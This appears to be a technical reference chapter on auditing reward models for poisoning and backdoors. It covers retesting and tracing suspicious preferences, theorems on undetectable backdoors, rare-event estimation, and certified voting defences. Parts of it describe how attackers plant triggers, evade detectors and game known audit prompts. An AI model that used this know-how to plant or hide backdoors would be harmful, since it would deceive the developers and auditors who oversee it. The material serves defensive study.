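Retesting on **fresh prompts** takes the least work, so it makes sense to do it first. At the same 0.1% rate, only 0.06 of the 60 chance hits would pass again on average. The auditor can also use far more pairs per name, since testing 101 names with 1,000 pairs each takes only about 100,000 pairs. It helps to have several language models write the replies, because quirks in one model's writing could produce the same false hit on every prompt.

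Wang and colleagues retested 17 candidate biases that had already passed a significance test corrected for multiple testing. They used new prompts, three rewriting models and a stricter threshold. Of the 17 biases, 13 held up for the reward model, and 10 of those also held up for the judge, including triple spacing. A retest can't filter out accidental preferences like this one, because they repeat as reliably as planted ones.

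The auditor should also **compare each hit with ordinary candidates**, meaning similar names that are about as common and appear in text with the same tone. If ordinary soft drinks win between 45% and 85% of their pairs, a drink that wins 80% is unremarkable. A win rate of 98% would be unusual but wouldn't prove poisoning, because some candidate always ranks first, and Christian and colleagues found some very odd favourites in models with no known poison. The comparison can also hide a real target. A model poisoned in favour of Coca Cola may raise Pepsi's score as well, making Coca Cola look normal for its group.

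### Comparing with other models

A matched control, trained on clean data from a clean base model, gives the best evidence about where a preference came from. If the control has the same preference, the audited model probably could have acquired it without poison. If the control lacks it, something in the audited model's extra data may have caused the preference, although two training runs can also differ by chance.

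A control model is hard to get because an auditor who doesn't know which examples are poisoned can't leave them out of its training data. The control has to be trained on data from a trusted source, which may differ from the suspect data in ways other than the poisoning.

An auditor who finds a preference can check whether several unrelated reward models share it, as *Alignment Tampering* does for the word "AI". If they don't, the favoured replies probably aren't simply better, but this doesn't show how the audited model came to prefer them.

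This kind of disagreement is common among unpoisoned models. According to Christian and colleagues, the choice between a Llama and a Gemma base explains about 27% of the variance in how differently reward models rank tokens. The comparison group should therefore include models with the same base as the suspect and some with other bases. The auditor can also check whether the base itself has the suspect's preference. In all 21 pairings of a Llama and a Gemma chat model, Llama leaned more towards "Freedom" as the greatest thing ever and Gemma more towards "Love". If the base already has the preference, poisoned comparisons probably didn't create it.

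A reward model's preferences also depend on who supplies the comparisons. In *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026) describe two OpenAI reward models, one trained on the preferences of ordinary users and the other on those of experts who knew the company's policies better. The users' model favoured confident replies that accepted the user's premise, while the experts' model put more weight on accuracy and following instructions. Some of this difference may come from the prompts and replies, which also differed between the groups.

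Agreement between models on a preference is fairly good evidence that nobody planted it by poisoning just one of them. The preference could still come from a poisoned dataset that they all used, or be undesirable even if nobody planted it. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) found that problems with length, sycophancy and overconfidence persist in five high-quality reward models.

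### Tracing a hit to its training examples

An auditor with access to the training data can look up every pair that mentions the name, count how often the reply that mentions it was preferred, and check who supplied those pairs. If one contributor added 2,000 replies that praise Coca Cola while answering unrelated questions, an attack is by far the most likely explanation. The auditor can then retrain the model without those pairs. If the preference disappears, those pairs probably caused it.

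A preference that a reward model learned from its training data may still be accidental. Tao and colleagues attribute natural triggers mainly to the make-up of the dataset, and honest annotators can easily prefer the same brand. The examples' supplier, timing and wording are better clues to intent than their effect on the model.

Finding no suspicious examples doesn't prove that a preference is accidental. An attacker may have only flipped labels, or deleted the poisoned pairs after training. The search will also find nothing for many accidental preferences, such as those inherited from the base model or the brand preferences in Parikh's study.

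### Accidental preferences can still do harm

The language model learns from the score, whether the preference behind it was planted or accidental. Skywork-V2-8B gave replies an average of 2.52 extra points for including specific made-up details about events that never happened. A language model trained on those scores may learn to invent such details, even though nobody wanted that. Sodhi and colleagues warn that training exaggerates this sort of misalignment. Tao and colleagues point out that an attacker who discovers an accidental trigger can use it just like a planted one.

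Developers can correct a preference without knowing its origin. For each shortcut it found, *RewardExplainer* took 500 preference pairs, added the shortcut to the worse reply, and kept the pairs where that reply was still clearly worse. Fine-tuning RM-Mistral-7B on these and an equal number of ordinary pairs raised its score on RewardHackBench, a test of resistance to such shortcuts, from 70.2 to 78.7. Ordinary pairs alone raised it to 76.2, so most of the gain didn't depend on knowing the shortcuts. The targeted pairs mattered more on another bias test, where the mixture raised the score from 69.0 to 74.5 and ordinary pairs alone raised it to 70.1. The model's score on a test of general judgement fell slightly, from 63.5 to 62.2.

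In the example with 101 hits, a developer could correct all of them, including the planted one, without identifying which was planted. At 500 pairs each, that would take about 50,000 rewritten pairs. Some of the hits might not need correcting, since a reward model's preference for one running shoe over another can be justified.

### When the origin matters

If a preference was planted, the attacker may have planted other things too. A preference for a name, for example, might be only the visible part of a target that also includes a trigger. The developer would need to remove the attacker's data, check other models trained on it, and look for further targets. An accidental preference gives no reason to distrust the supplier, and a false accusation could do harm.

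The attacker already knows about a planted preference and can exploit it immediately, whereas someone has to discover an accidental one first. If the developer can't tell whether a preference was planted, it would be safer to stop using the reward model's scores until they have corrected it.

The best repair may also depend on whether the preference was planted. Liu and colleagues found planted backdoors in classifiers easier to remove than natural backdoors, which can reflect a real similarity between two classes. They argue that people should not use a model with a planted backdoor, but can use one with natural backdoors if they take precautions.

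## What theory rules out

Every search so far has relied on some assumption about the target, such as a list of names, a suspected behaviour or a side effect like memorised text. Theoretical work shows that auditors need such assumptions. It also shows that an attacker who controls training can hide a backdoor from every practical test. These proofs concern idealised settings, though, and a reward model poisoned with a few thousand comparisons fits some of those settings much better than others.

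### Detectors that don't know the attack

Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, asked whether a universal detector, one that works against every attack, could exist. In their setting, either all $N$ training samples come from a clean distribution $P_0$, or an attacker has replaced a fraction $\gamma$ of them with draws from another distribution $P_b$. The two cases are equally likely, and the detector must classify the training set as clean or poisoned. Its error is the average of its false-alarm and miss rates, so guessing gives 0.5.

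The answer depends on what the detector knows. Pichler and colleagues define four types:

| Type | What the detector receives |
|---|---|
| 0 | The trained model and some extra clean samples |
| 1 | The training set and some extra clean samples |
| 2 | The training set and the exact clean distribution $P_0$ |
| 3 | The training set, $P_0$ and the exact poisoned distribution $P_b$ |

An auditor who downloads a reward model is at best a Type 0 detector. Each type can do everything the types above it in the table can do, so any limit on Type 2 also applies to Types 0 and 1.

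Even Type 3 would fail if poisoned samples barely differed from clean ones, so the theorems cover only attacks where the total variation distance between $P_0$ and $P_b$ is at least $1-\beta$. This distance is the largest difference between an event's probabilities under the two distributions. With $\beta=0.001$, there is always some test that at least 99.9% of poisoned samples and at most 0.1% of clean samples pass.

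A Type 3 detector is given that test, so its task is easy. Suppose the attacker poisons 1% of the data and the detector checks 1,000 samples. Clean data would produce at most one pass on average, and poisoned data would produce about ten or more. Raising the alarm at five passes keeps the error below 2%.

A Type 2 detector has to manage without the test. Theorem 1 states that an error of at most $\alpha$ against every allowed attack requires

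$$N \ge \sqrt{L(\beta K-1)+L^2/4}\;-\;L/2$$

where $K$ is the number of different samples that could occur and $L=\ln\frac{1}{2\alpha}$. If $K$ is infinite, the worst-case error is 0.5 however large the training set is. Extra clean samples don't help, and the bound is the same whatever share of the data the attacker replaces.

Take samples of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 128,000, with $\alpha=0.1$ and $\beta=0.001$. There are $1.4\times10^{102}$ possible samples, and the bound is about $4.7\times10^{49}$ training samples. A real preference pair is usually much longer than 20 tokens. Even at three tokens the bound is 1.8 million, about five times the size of the SHP dataset. Pichler and colleagues give the figures for common datasets at the same $\alpha$ and $\beta$:

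| Dataset | Possible samples | Training samples needed, at least |
|---|---|---|
| LISA (traffic signs) | $256^{307200}$ | $10^{369904}$ |
| ImageNet (photographs) | $256^{150528}$ | $10^{181252}$ |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | $256^{3072}$ | $10^{3697}$ |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | $256^{784}$ | $10^{942}$ |
| MNIST in pure black and white | $2^{784}$ | $10^{116}$ |
| Adult (census records) | $10^{21.86}$ | $10^{9}$ |
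| Heart Disease (patient records) | $10^{13.51}$ | $10^{5}$ |
| Iris (flower measurements) | $10^{6.35}$ | $10^{1}$ |

Only Iris comes out at a realistic size. The formula gives about 60 samples, and the dataset has 150. But this means only that Theorem 1 doesn't rule out a universal detector there. Theorem 2 gives a condition under which a Type 2 detector with error $\alpha$ definitely exists:

$$N > \frac{K^2}{2\gamma^2(1-\beta)^2}\,\ln\frac{2K}{\alpha}$$

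This detector counts how often each possible sample occurs and raises an alarm if the frequencies are too far from $P_0$. For Iris, the condition requires about $4\times10^{13}$ samples even if the attacker replaced the whole dataset. With only ten possible samples and 1% poison, the condition still requires 2.7 million. Neither theorem settles the wide range of cases between them.

### The attack behind the bound

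In the proof's worst case, which is very different from an attack on a real reward model, every possible clean sample is equally likely. The attacker chooses a random 0.1% of all possible samples and draws the poison only from those. The subset is not given to the detector, so each poisoned sample looks like a clean one. The only clue is that samples repeat slightly more often than they would in clean data. As in the birthday problem, repeats become likely only once the number of draws approaches the square root of the number of options. For 20-token samples, the poisoned subset has $1.4\times10^{99}$ members, and its square root is $3.7\times10^{49}$, close to the bound.

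Samples of 20 tokens drawn uniformly at random would be gibberish, and a random subset of them would share no topic, name or phrase. The planted pairs in *Best-of-Venom*, by contrast, repeat one name thousands of times. The theorem's definition of a backdoor also includes any change to the training data, even one that leaves the trained model's behavior exactly the same and would be harmless to miss.

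Despite this result, detection can work in specific scenarios, as several of the scanners described earlier show. Pichler and colleagues stress this, and conclude that a working detector must make assumptions about the attack or the data, openly or implicitly. BAIT, for instance, assumes a fixed planted response. Pichler and colleagues also prove that if the set of possible attacks is narrow enough for a detector to learn from clean samples what counts as abnormal, Type 1 can come as close to Type 3 as desired, given enough clean samples.

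An attacker who knows what a detector assumes may be able to evade it. In a small example, the detector projects labelled points onto a fixed line and runs a standard statistical test on the projections. The attacker, who knows the line, flips the labels of half of the 150 points and moves them so that their projections still follow the clean distribution. The classifier's decision boundary shifts, but the test does not detect the change (p = 0.24).

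Theorem 1 applies to reward models without changes, because its proof concerns only the training data and doesn't depend on the type of output. An auditor therefore can't avoid this limit by examining scores instead of labels.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

A malicious trainer can do more than a data poisoner. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that hires a firm to train a classifier for loan applications. The firm keeps a secret key that it can use to slightly alter any application so that the classifier approves it. Could the bank tell this classifier from an honestly trained one?

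To answer this, Goldwasser and colleagues compare the models $h$ that an honest training procedure produces with the models $\tilde h$ that the malicious one produces. The backdoor is undetectable if every efficient algorithm $A$ satisfies

$$\big|\Pr[A(h)=1]-\Pr[A(\tilde h)=1]\big|\le n^{-\omega(1)}$$

Here $n$ is a security parameter, similar to the length of a cryptographic key, and "efficient" means that running time grows at most polynomially with $n$. The right-hand side shrinks faster than $1/n^k$ for every fixed $k$. Under black-box undetectability, $A$ can only query the model, while under white-box undetectability $A$ also receives the model's complete description, including the weights.

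The black-box theorem covers every training procedure. It assumes only that some functions are easy to compute but hard to invert (one-way functions), as most of modern cryptography does. Without the key, no efficient algorithm can find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original differ. Seeing inputs that activate the backdoor doesn't help anyone without the key make new ones.

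The white-box theorems cover far fewer models. One covers random Fourier features, a method that trains a linear classifier on one layer of random cosine units. It assumes that certain lattice problems are hard, the same kind of assumption that supports post-quantum cryptography. The other covers networks with one hidden layer of random ReLU units. It assumes the hardness of sparse PCA, the problem of telling pure noise from noise that varies slightly more along a hidden direction involving few coordinates.

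In both cases the trainer runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. So proof that the firm ran the right code on the right data would not reassure the bank unless the bank could also check where the random numbers came from.

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that in the lattice-based result, someone without the key can efficiently find more powerful adversarial inputs than the key provides. The backdoor is still undetectable, but it gives its owner no special power.

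### Extensions to larger networks

Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024), in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, prove that a backdoor can be white-box undetectable under any training procedure if the developer obfuscates the network before release. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it behaves the same but its code is very hard to understand. The theorem assumes one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation, a strong form of obfuscation that is still far too slow for practical use. The paper extends the idea to language models, assuming a method exists for hiding messages in ordinary-looking text. An auditor could reasonably be suspicious of an obfuscated reward model, since developers don't normally release models that way.

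*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan et al., May 2026) extended white-box undetectability to pre-trained image classifiers, including convolutional networks and vision transformers. The paper proves that if sparse PCA is hard, no efficient algorithm given all the weights can tell the backdoored classifier from a clean one with constant advantage. The clean classifier here is the original with a little random noise added to its weights.

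The proof assumes that the original classifier favours its top class by a clear margin on nearly all inputs, so that the noise doesn't change its predictions. The guarantee is also weaker than the one from 2022. The advantage tends to zero as the network gets wider, but the theorem gives no rate, so it gives no bound for a network of a particular size.

In experiments on nine combinations of network and dataset, three detectors, including Neural Cleanse, had an average advantage of 0.12, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect detection. However, the attack sometimes damaged the model. One network's accuracy on photographed house numbers fell to 85.2%, while the clean reference stayed at 94.3%. An auditor who knew what accuracy to expect could have noticed the drop. For the vision transformers, accuracy fell by less than 1.5 points.

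Bogdanov and colleagues prove the strongest kind of undetectability, which holds even against an auditor with unlimited computing power. If the first layer compresses $n$ input numbers into $m$, the total variation distance between the honest and backdoored models is at most about $\sqrt{m/n}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. The key lets its owner find very different inputs with almost identical outputs, but unlike the key in the loan example, it doesn't let the owner choose the output.

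The theorem requires a random, fixed first layer, inputs that are whole numbers in a limited range, and remaining layers that roughly preserve distances. A reward model falls outside the theorem because it reduces a long list of activations to one number, which can't preserve distances. The result would mean little for a reward model anyway, because anyone can find two very different replies with nearly the same score.

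| Result | Models covered | What the auditor may see | Proved for a single real-valued score? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, black-box | Any | Outputs only | Yes, for scores between −1 and 1 |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, white-box | Classifiers with one layer of random features | Weights and training data | No |
| Kalavasis and colleagues | Networks obfuscated before release | Weights | Stated for two classes |
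| Choudhary and colleagues | Pre-trained image classifiers | Weights | No, the proof needs a margin between classes |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep networks with a random first layer | Weights, with unlimited computation | No, the conditions exclude it |

The margin would be hard to replace in a reward model. A small amount of noise leaves a classifier's top label unchanged, but it changes every score a little and reverses the ranking of any two replies whose scores were nearly equal, so the noisy reference would no longer compute the same function as the original. Considering only pairs with a large score gap might repair the proof, but that is unproved.

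### What undetectability would mean for a reward model

The black-box theorem applies to reward models too, because its proof covers real-valued outputs and an auditor can rescale any bounded score to lie between −1 and 1. Comparing two replies doesn't help the auditor, because a comparison is equivalent to two queries.

An undetectable backdoor responds only to inputs that nobody can find without the key, so it can't be a general preference for a brand, a topic or longer answers. Most of the targets in this reference can be found without a key. An auditor who happens to try a reply that praises Coca Cola will see the preference for it, and a search of the vocabulary will turn up the trigger "SUDO".

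Undetectability also limits the harm a backdoor can do. Training a language model against a reward model is itself an efficient procedure, and it normally uses only the scores. If no such procedure can distinguish the backdoored reward model from the honest one, language models trained against the two must be indistinguishable too. To affect training, the attacker would need to get activating inputs into it, for example by supplying some of the prompts. The danger is more direct if the developer also uses the reward model to choose between replies for live users, because the attacker can then type the activating input.

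Fine-tuning might not remove such a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a malicious trainer can turn any network into one of similar size that computes the same function but is unchanged by gradient descent. They also propose a defence that doesn't require detection, in which the model's outputs are averaged over many slightly altered copies of each input. This works for bounded real-valued outputs, but only if the correct output changes smoothly with the input and the defender knows roughly how much the attacker alters the input. Smoothness is a doubtful assumption for text, where adding "not" can turn good advice into bad.

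No repair that takes less work than learning from scratch can work for every distribution of inputs. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024) considers a defender who queries a suspect model to learn a clean one. An earlier theorem shows that when the method must work for every distribution, querying gives no general advantage over random labelled examples. Querying can help a great deal when the distribution or type of function is restricted.

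### An attacker who only adds comparisons

Most of the attacks on reward models described so far flip labels or add preference pairs. The developer then trains the model, and the attacker controls neither the weights nor the randomness used in training. None of the undetectability theorems applies to this attacker, because each requires control over one or the other.

Data poisoning may well be easier to detect. Goldwasser and colleagues think strategies based on it would probably not be undetectable in their sense, because existing spectral methods can pick up the traces it leaves in a network. Choudhary and colleagues note that poisoning influences the weights only indirectly and can leave separable signatures. The trace that "SUDO" left in a poisoned reward model's activations fits this view.

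Theorem 1 from Pichler and colleagues covers an attacker who changes only the data, so an auditor who trained the reward model in-house can't have a universal detector. But no theorem here shows that realistic preference poisoning is hard to detect. For a reward model downloaded from a stranger, the cryptographic results also matter, because the stranger may have controlled every part of its training.

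### Checking one input at a time

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, avoid the problem of undetectable backdoors by giving the defender an easier task. The defender doesn't have to judge the model as a whole, only to say whether a particular input activates a backdoor. They define this as a game over a class $\mathcal{F}$ of functions that output 0 or 1:

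1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an honest function $f$ from the class.
2. A random draw from that distribution fixes the trigger $x^*$.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function $f^*$ from the same class. It must differ from $f$ at $x^*$ and on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with $x^*$, and has to say which. Each case has a 50% chance.

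Defence is possible because the trigger is drawn at random after the attacker has committed to $f$. Suppose every function in the class outputs 1 on exactly one input. An attacker who saw $x^*$ first could choose the $f$ that outputs 1 there, then plant a backdoor by moving the 1 to a random input. With or without the backdoor, the defender would see a function with one special input and be asked about an unrelated one, so they could do no better than guess.

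With unlimited computing time, the defender's best chance of winning depends on the class's VC dimension. This is the size of the largest set of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of 0s and 1s. If it is $d$, the best winning probability is

$$\max\left(\tfrac12,\;1-\Theta(d\,\varepsilon)\right)$$

where $\Theta$ hides a constant factor. The backdoor therefore has to affect far fewer than one input in $d$ for the defence to be reliable.

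The defender wins by relearning the function from its own outputs. The defender runs the suspect function on about $1/(5\varepsilon)$ random inputs, few enough that they probably include none where the backdoor changes the answer. A learning algorithm then uses the results to predict the output on the input being checked. The defender repeats this with fresh samples, takes a majority vote of the predictions, and rejects the input if the majority prediction differs from the suspect function's output.

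In the proof, the chance of losing is roughly $15d\varepsilon$, where $d$ is the VC dimension and $\varepsilon$ is the fraction of inputs the backdoor affects. With $d=1{,}000$ and a backdoor that affects one input in a million, the chance is 1.5%. At one input in 10,000, the formula gives 150%, which guarantees nothing. The VC dimension of a large neural network is typically at least comparable to its number of parameters. For a reward model with 3 billion parameters, the backdoor would have to affect far fewer than one input in 3 billion. A preference for a well-known brand would affect many more inputs than that, so the theorem gives no useful protection against it.

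This strategy can also take exponential time. Christiano and colleagues prove that a fast defence exists whenever a fast algorithm can learn the class of functions. But for the class of all polynomial-size circuits, which includes any efficient computation, they prove that no polynomial-time defender can do noticeably better than guessing, even when the backdoor changes the output on a single input. This second result assumes that one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist.

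The proof by Christiano and colleagues doesn't settle whether trained networks can be defended. They think ordinary training is unlikely to produce a circuit like the one in their proof, though they consider less formal kinds of obfuscation much more plausible. They also show that defence can be easier than learning. For small decision trees with uniformly random inputs, the defender only needs to check how many steps the tree takes to reach its answer, because an unusually long path is suspicious. Whether an efficient defence exists for shallow circuits is an open question.

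### From yes-or-no answers to scores

Christiano and colleagues suggest a version of the game for real-valued functions, in which the average squared difference between $f$ and $f^*$ must be at most $\varepsilon$, but the two functions must differ by at least 1 at the trigger. They do not prove the VC bound for this version.

The negative result extends to real-valued circuits. A circuit that outputs 0 or 1 is also a real-valued function, and changing its answer changes the output by 1, so the same attack defeats efficient defenders in any class of real-valued circuits that includes the 0-or-1 circuits. The positive bound is harder to extend because VC dimension is defined for yes-or-no functions. The suggested definition also suits reward models poorly, because it would count adding 5 points to every reply to one prompt as a backdoor, even though the replies' ranking stays the same.

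An auditor can avoid part of this problem by treating the reward model as a function that takes a prompt with two replies and outputs 1 if the first reply scores higher. The original bound then applies directly, using the VC dimension of these comparison functions. The bound covers reversed rankings but not changes in the size of a score gap, which can also affect what a language model learns under PPO.

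The assumption that the trigger is random is a bigger obstacle. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024), which studies a related game, notes that defence is harder when the attacker can choose the distribution and easier when the attacker can't choose the inputs. Someone who poisons a reward model to favour Coca Cola has chosen the drink deliberately, and someone who plants "SUDO" has chosen a string that a random draw would almost never produce, because it hardly ever appears in ordinary prompts. The bound therefore gives no guarantee against either attack.

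## What an audit can guarantee

No audit can show that a reward model is free of every possible backdoor, but narrower guarantees are possible. An auditor can test for every target on a list, or test random prompts to put an upper bound on how often the model fails. A developer who controls training can also limit how much a small number of poisoned pairs could change the model, whatever their target. Each guarantee depends on a condition that is easy to omit from a report.

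### Every target on a list

Suppose an auditor compares replies that mention a candidate name $c$ with ordinary good replies. Let $w_c$ be the candidate's true win rate, meaning its rate over all the prompts and replies that the auditor might have drawn. A large enough test then supports a coverage guarantee, a proved statement of which targets the audit would have found:

$$\text{if } w_c \ge w_1,\ \text{ then } \Pr(\text{the audit flags } c)\ge 0.95, \quad\text{for every } c \text{ on the list}$$

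An audit of 100,000 names in two tones has 200,000 candidates, each tested on 200 pairs. The auditor flags any candidate that wins at least 137 of its pairs. If no candidate's true win rate is above 50%, the chance of any false alarm in the audit is about 2%. A candidate with a true win rate of 74% or more has at least a 95% chance of being flagged, so $w_1$ is 74%.

The guarantee doesn't cover smaller effects, even when they matter. More than 99% of the time, this test would miss a planted preference that raised a name's win rate from 22% to 60%, although a comparison with a matched control could reveal it.

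The win rate also depends on the probe format, which includes the prompts, the language model that wrote the replies and where the name appears in those replies. The guarantee doesn't cover a preference limited to one topic, because such a preference barely changes the win rate over all prompts.

The auditor also has to draw the prompts at random from a source that the attacker can't predict. An attacker who knew the 200 prompts in advance could train the model to behave normally on exactly those.

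### A bound from random prompts

Random sampling needs no list of targets. If the model fails on a fraction $q$ of prompts, the chance that $n$ random prompts show no failure is $(1-q)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the largest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result:

$$(1-q)^n=0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad q = 1-0.05^{1/n}\approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If 30,000 probes produce no failures, the auditor can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000. If one probe fails, the auditor can only be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1 in 6,300.

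Applying this bound to a reward model requires a careful definition of failure. Unpoisoned reward models disagree with more than a quarter of the labels in ordinary test data, so counting every disagreement as a failure would never give a clean result. An auditor with a matched control could count only strong reversals, where the control and the audited model favor opposite replies, each with at least 95% probability.

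The bound applies only to the distribution the auditor sampled from. Suppose a trigger string appears in one in a billion ordinary prompts. The chance that 30,000 random prompts include it is 0.003%, so the auditor would almost certainly get a clean result, and the failure rate on ordinary prompts would in fact be tiny. An attacker who types the trigger into every prompt creates a different distribution, on which the model may fail every time.

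Even without an attacker, a failure-rate bound of 1 in 10,000 may be too high, because it would allow 100 failures in a training run with a million prompts.

### Failures too rare to sample

Lowering the sampling bound to one in a billion would take about 3 billion clean probes. Several recent methods are designed to estimate such small probabilities with far fewer probes, but so far only for language models.

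In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) extrapolate from the worst queries in a small test. For each query, they measure the probability $p$ that the model's answer shows a given behaviour, such as explaining how to make a dangerous chemical. They assume that the highest values of $-\log(-\log p)$ increase linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries, so each tenfold increase in queries multiplies $-\log p$ for the worst query by the same factor. If the worst of 100 queries has $p=e^{-10}$ and the worst of 1,000 has $p=e^{-8}$, the factor is 0.8, and the forecast for the worst of 100,000 queries is $p=e^{-5.12}$, or about 0.6%.

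One study used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000, and 72% of the forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value. About a third were too low. The method assumes that the large set comes from the same distribution as the small one and that its tail is smooth. A planted trigger breaks the second assumption, because even the worst results from ordinary queries don't show what a password-like string would do.

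A second approach divides one very rare event into a series of more common ones. If $s$ measures how close an input comes to a failure at $s\ge\tau$, and $L_1<\dots<L_K=\tau$ are intermediate levels, then

$$\Pr(s\ge\tau)=\Pr(s\ge L_1)\prod_{k=2}^{K}\Pr(s\ge L_k \mid s\ge L_{k-1})$$

A probability of one in a billion can be split into nine steps of one in ten, and each step can be estimated from a few thousand samples. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) applied this to the internal activations of transformers with one, two or four layers. It estimated how often a chosen token would be the model's top prediction, for tokens with true probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$. Parulekar and Liu could check the results because earlier researchers had run each model on about 4 billion random inputs.

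Methods that searched for inputs instead of activations often found none that produced the rarest tokens, so they estimated those tokens' probability as zero. An auditor could easily mistake that for a clean result. Another activation method tended to overestimate the probabilities. Parulekar and Liu's method had less bias, but some of its estimates were far too low because it samples from a simplified model of the activations that doesn't always match their real distribution.

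For a reward model, $s$ could be the worse reply's score minus the better reply's score, which the auditor can compute directly. The method would still need inputs that approach the failure gradually. If half of a trigger has no effect on $s$, reaching an intermediate level of $s$ brings the method no closer to the whole trigger.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) extends tail estimation to models that auditors can reach only through an API. Its estimates agreed closely with plain sampling wherever the researchers ran both, but they didn't validate its estimates of much smaller probabilities. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) explains that learning to guide a search for rare events is also difficult, because an event with probability $\mu$ turns up only about once in $1/\mu$ ordinary runs, which leaves few examples to learn from.

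All of these methods produce estimates rather than proven bounds, and they all start from a named behaviour. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman and Gillman, 2026) defines the event before estimating its probability, and an auditor who doesn't suspect a particular behaviour can't define the event.

### Votes that outnumber the poisoned pairs

A guarantee that holds for any target has to come from how the model is trained. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) splits the training data into $k$ parts, trains one model on each part and combines their predictions by vote. A hash of each example decides which part it joins, so adding or removing one example doesn't move any of the others, and each addition or removal affects at most one model.

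Suppose $a$ of the $k$ reward models prefer reply A and $b$ prefer reply B, with $a>b$. In the worst case, every poisoned pair takes a vote from A and gives it to B. After $m$ such pairs the vote is $a-m$ to $b+m$, so A still wins if

$$a-b>2m$$

The developer doesn't need clean data to check the inequality. If the observed votes satisfy it, removing any $m$ pairs from the training data would leave the winner unchanged, even if those pairs included all the poisoned ones.

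A unanimous vote gives the largest possible margin, $a-b=k$, so protecting against $m$ poisoned pairs takes more than $2m$ models. The table applies this bound to the *Best-of-Venom* attack on HH-RLHF, where 2,000 of the 46,000 pairs were poisoned.

| Poisoned pairs to withstand | Models needed if the vote is unanimous | Training pairs per model |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 41 | about 1,100 |
| 200 | 401 | about 115 |
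| 2,000 | 4,001 | about 11 |

A reward model trained on 11 pairs would mostly reflect the language model it started from. Even 41 models trained on 1,100 pairs each would often disagree, because human preferences are noisy. A 30 to 11 vote among them would withstand only 9 poisoned pairs.

Flipping a label amounts to removing one example and adding another. If the hash depends on the label, the two examples can land in different parts and change two votes, so withstanding 2,000 flips would take more than 8,000 models. The developer can avoid this by hashing only the prompt and the two replies, with the replies sorted alphabetically.

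The guarantee covers any trigger, entity or behaviour, but it applies to each comparison separately. Votes on a prompt containing "SUDO" may differ from votes on the same prompt without it, so a large margin on ordinary prompts doesn't guarantee a large margin on prompts with the trigger. But the developer can check the margin of every comparison as it comes up. If a prompt with the trigger gets a large enough margin, the poisoned pairs didn't decide that result.

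In *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, Rose and Oprea (2026) also allow the attacker to change the test input. They train on random subsets of the data, add random noise to the examples and the test input, and average the predictions. Their certificate covers every change to the input up to a stated size. It could therefore cover triggers of that size or smaller without the auditor having to identify them first, but the framework is for classifiers, and the Gaussian, Laplace and uniform noise in their experiments suits numerical inputs better than text.

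Voting also produces a ranking, while PPO needs a score. One possible solution is to fix a reference reply for each prompt and score any other reply by the median, across the $k$ models, of its score gap from the reference. Changing $m$ models can move the median by at most $m$ places in the sorted list. With 41 models and 5 poisoned pairs, the median without the poison must lie between the 16th and 26th of the observed gaps. If those two gaps are close in value, the poison can't have changed the score much.

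### Fewer models with stronger guarantees

The basic bound assumes that one poisoned example can completely control any model trained on it. This is very pessimistic for a model with 1,100 training pairs. If changing any one of the 41 models' votes took at least 5 label flips, an attacker would need at least $21\times5=105$ flips to overturn a unanimous vote. For a unanimous vote to withstand 2,000 label flips, each model would have to tolerate 95 of them, or about 9% of its training data.

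*Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) calculates these numbers for image classifiers and combines them into a certificate for the whole vote. For the median image in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, 10 models certified this way withstood up to 26.5% more label flips than 1,000 models with the basic bound.

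The exact calculation works for infinitely wide networks, which behave like a simpler kind of model called a kernel method. Networks of ordinary width required an existing method that bounds how far training can move the parameters, and those bounds quickly become too loose to be useful. A developer therefore can't yet calculate how many flips a large reward model would resist.

### Certificates tested on preference data

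Nobody appears to have published a poisoning certificate for a large reward model. The closest work on preference data is Ghitu and Wicker's *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026). They split HH-RLHF into 20 parts, trained a language model on each with DPO, and had the models vote on every token. A vote among 20 models can withstand at most nine changes to the data. The table gives the share of test prompts for which a simple vote guaranteed the first token of the answer.

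| Language model | 1 change | 5 changes | 9 changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, 1 billion parameters | 94.6% | 70.2% | 45.5% |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 86.3% | 45.2% | 9.6% |
| Qwen 1.5, 4 billion | 91.8% | 67.4% | 22.5% |

A second round of voting between the two leading tokens raised the values in the last column to 42–62%. The guarantees shrank quickly with length. The simple vote protected an average of about six tokens against one change and half a token or less against nine.

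Ghitu and Wicker also certify a weaker property, that an attacker can't make the models produce one particular harmful text. This guarantee held for an average of eight or nine tokens against nine changes. The developer has to name the harmful text first, so the guarantee doesn't help much when the target is unknown.

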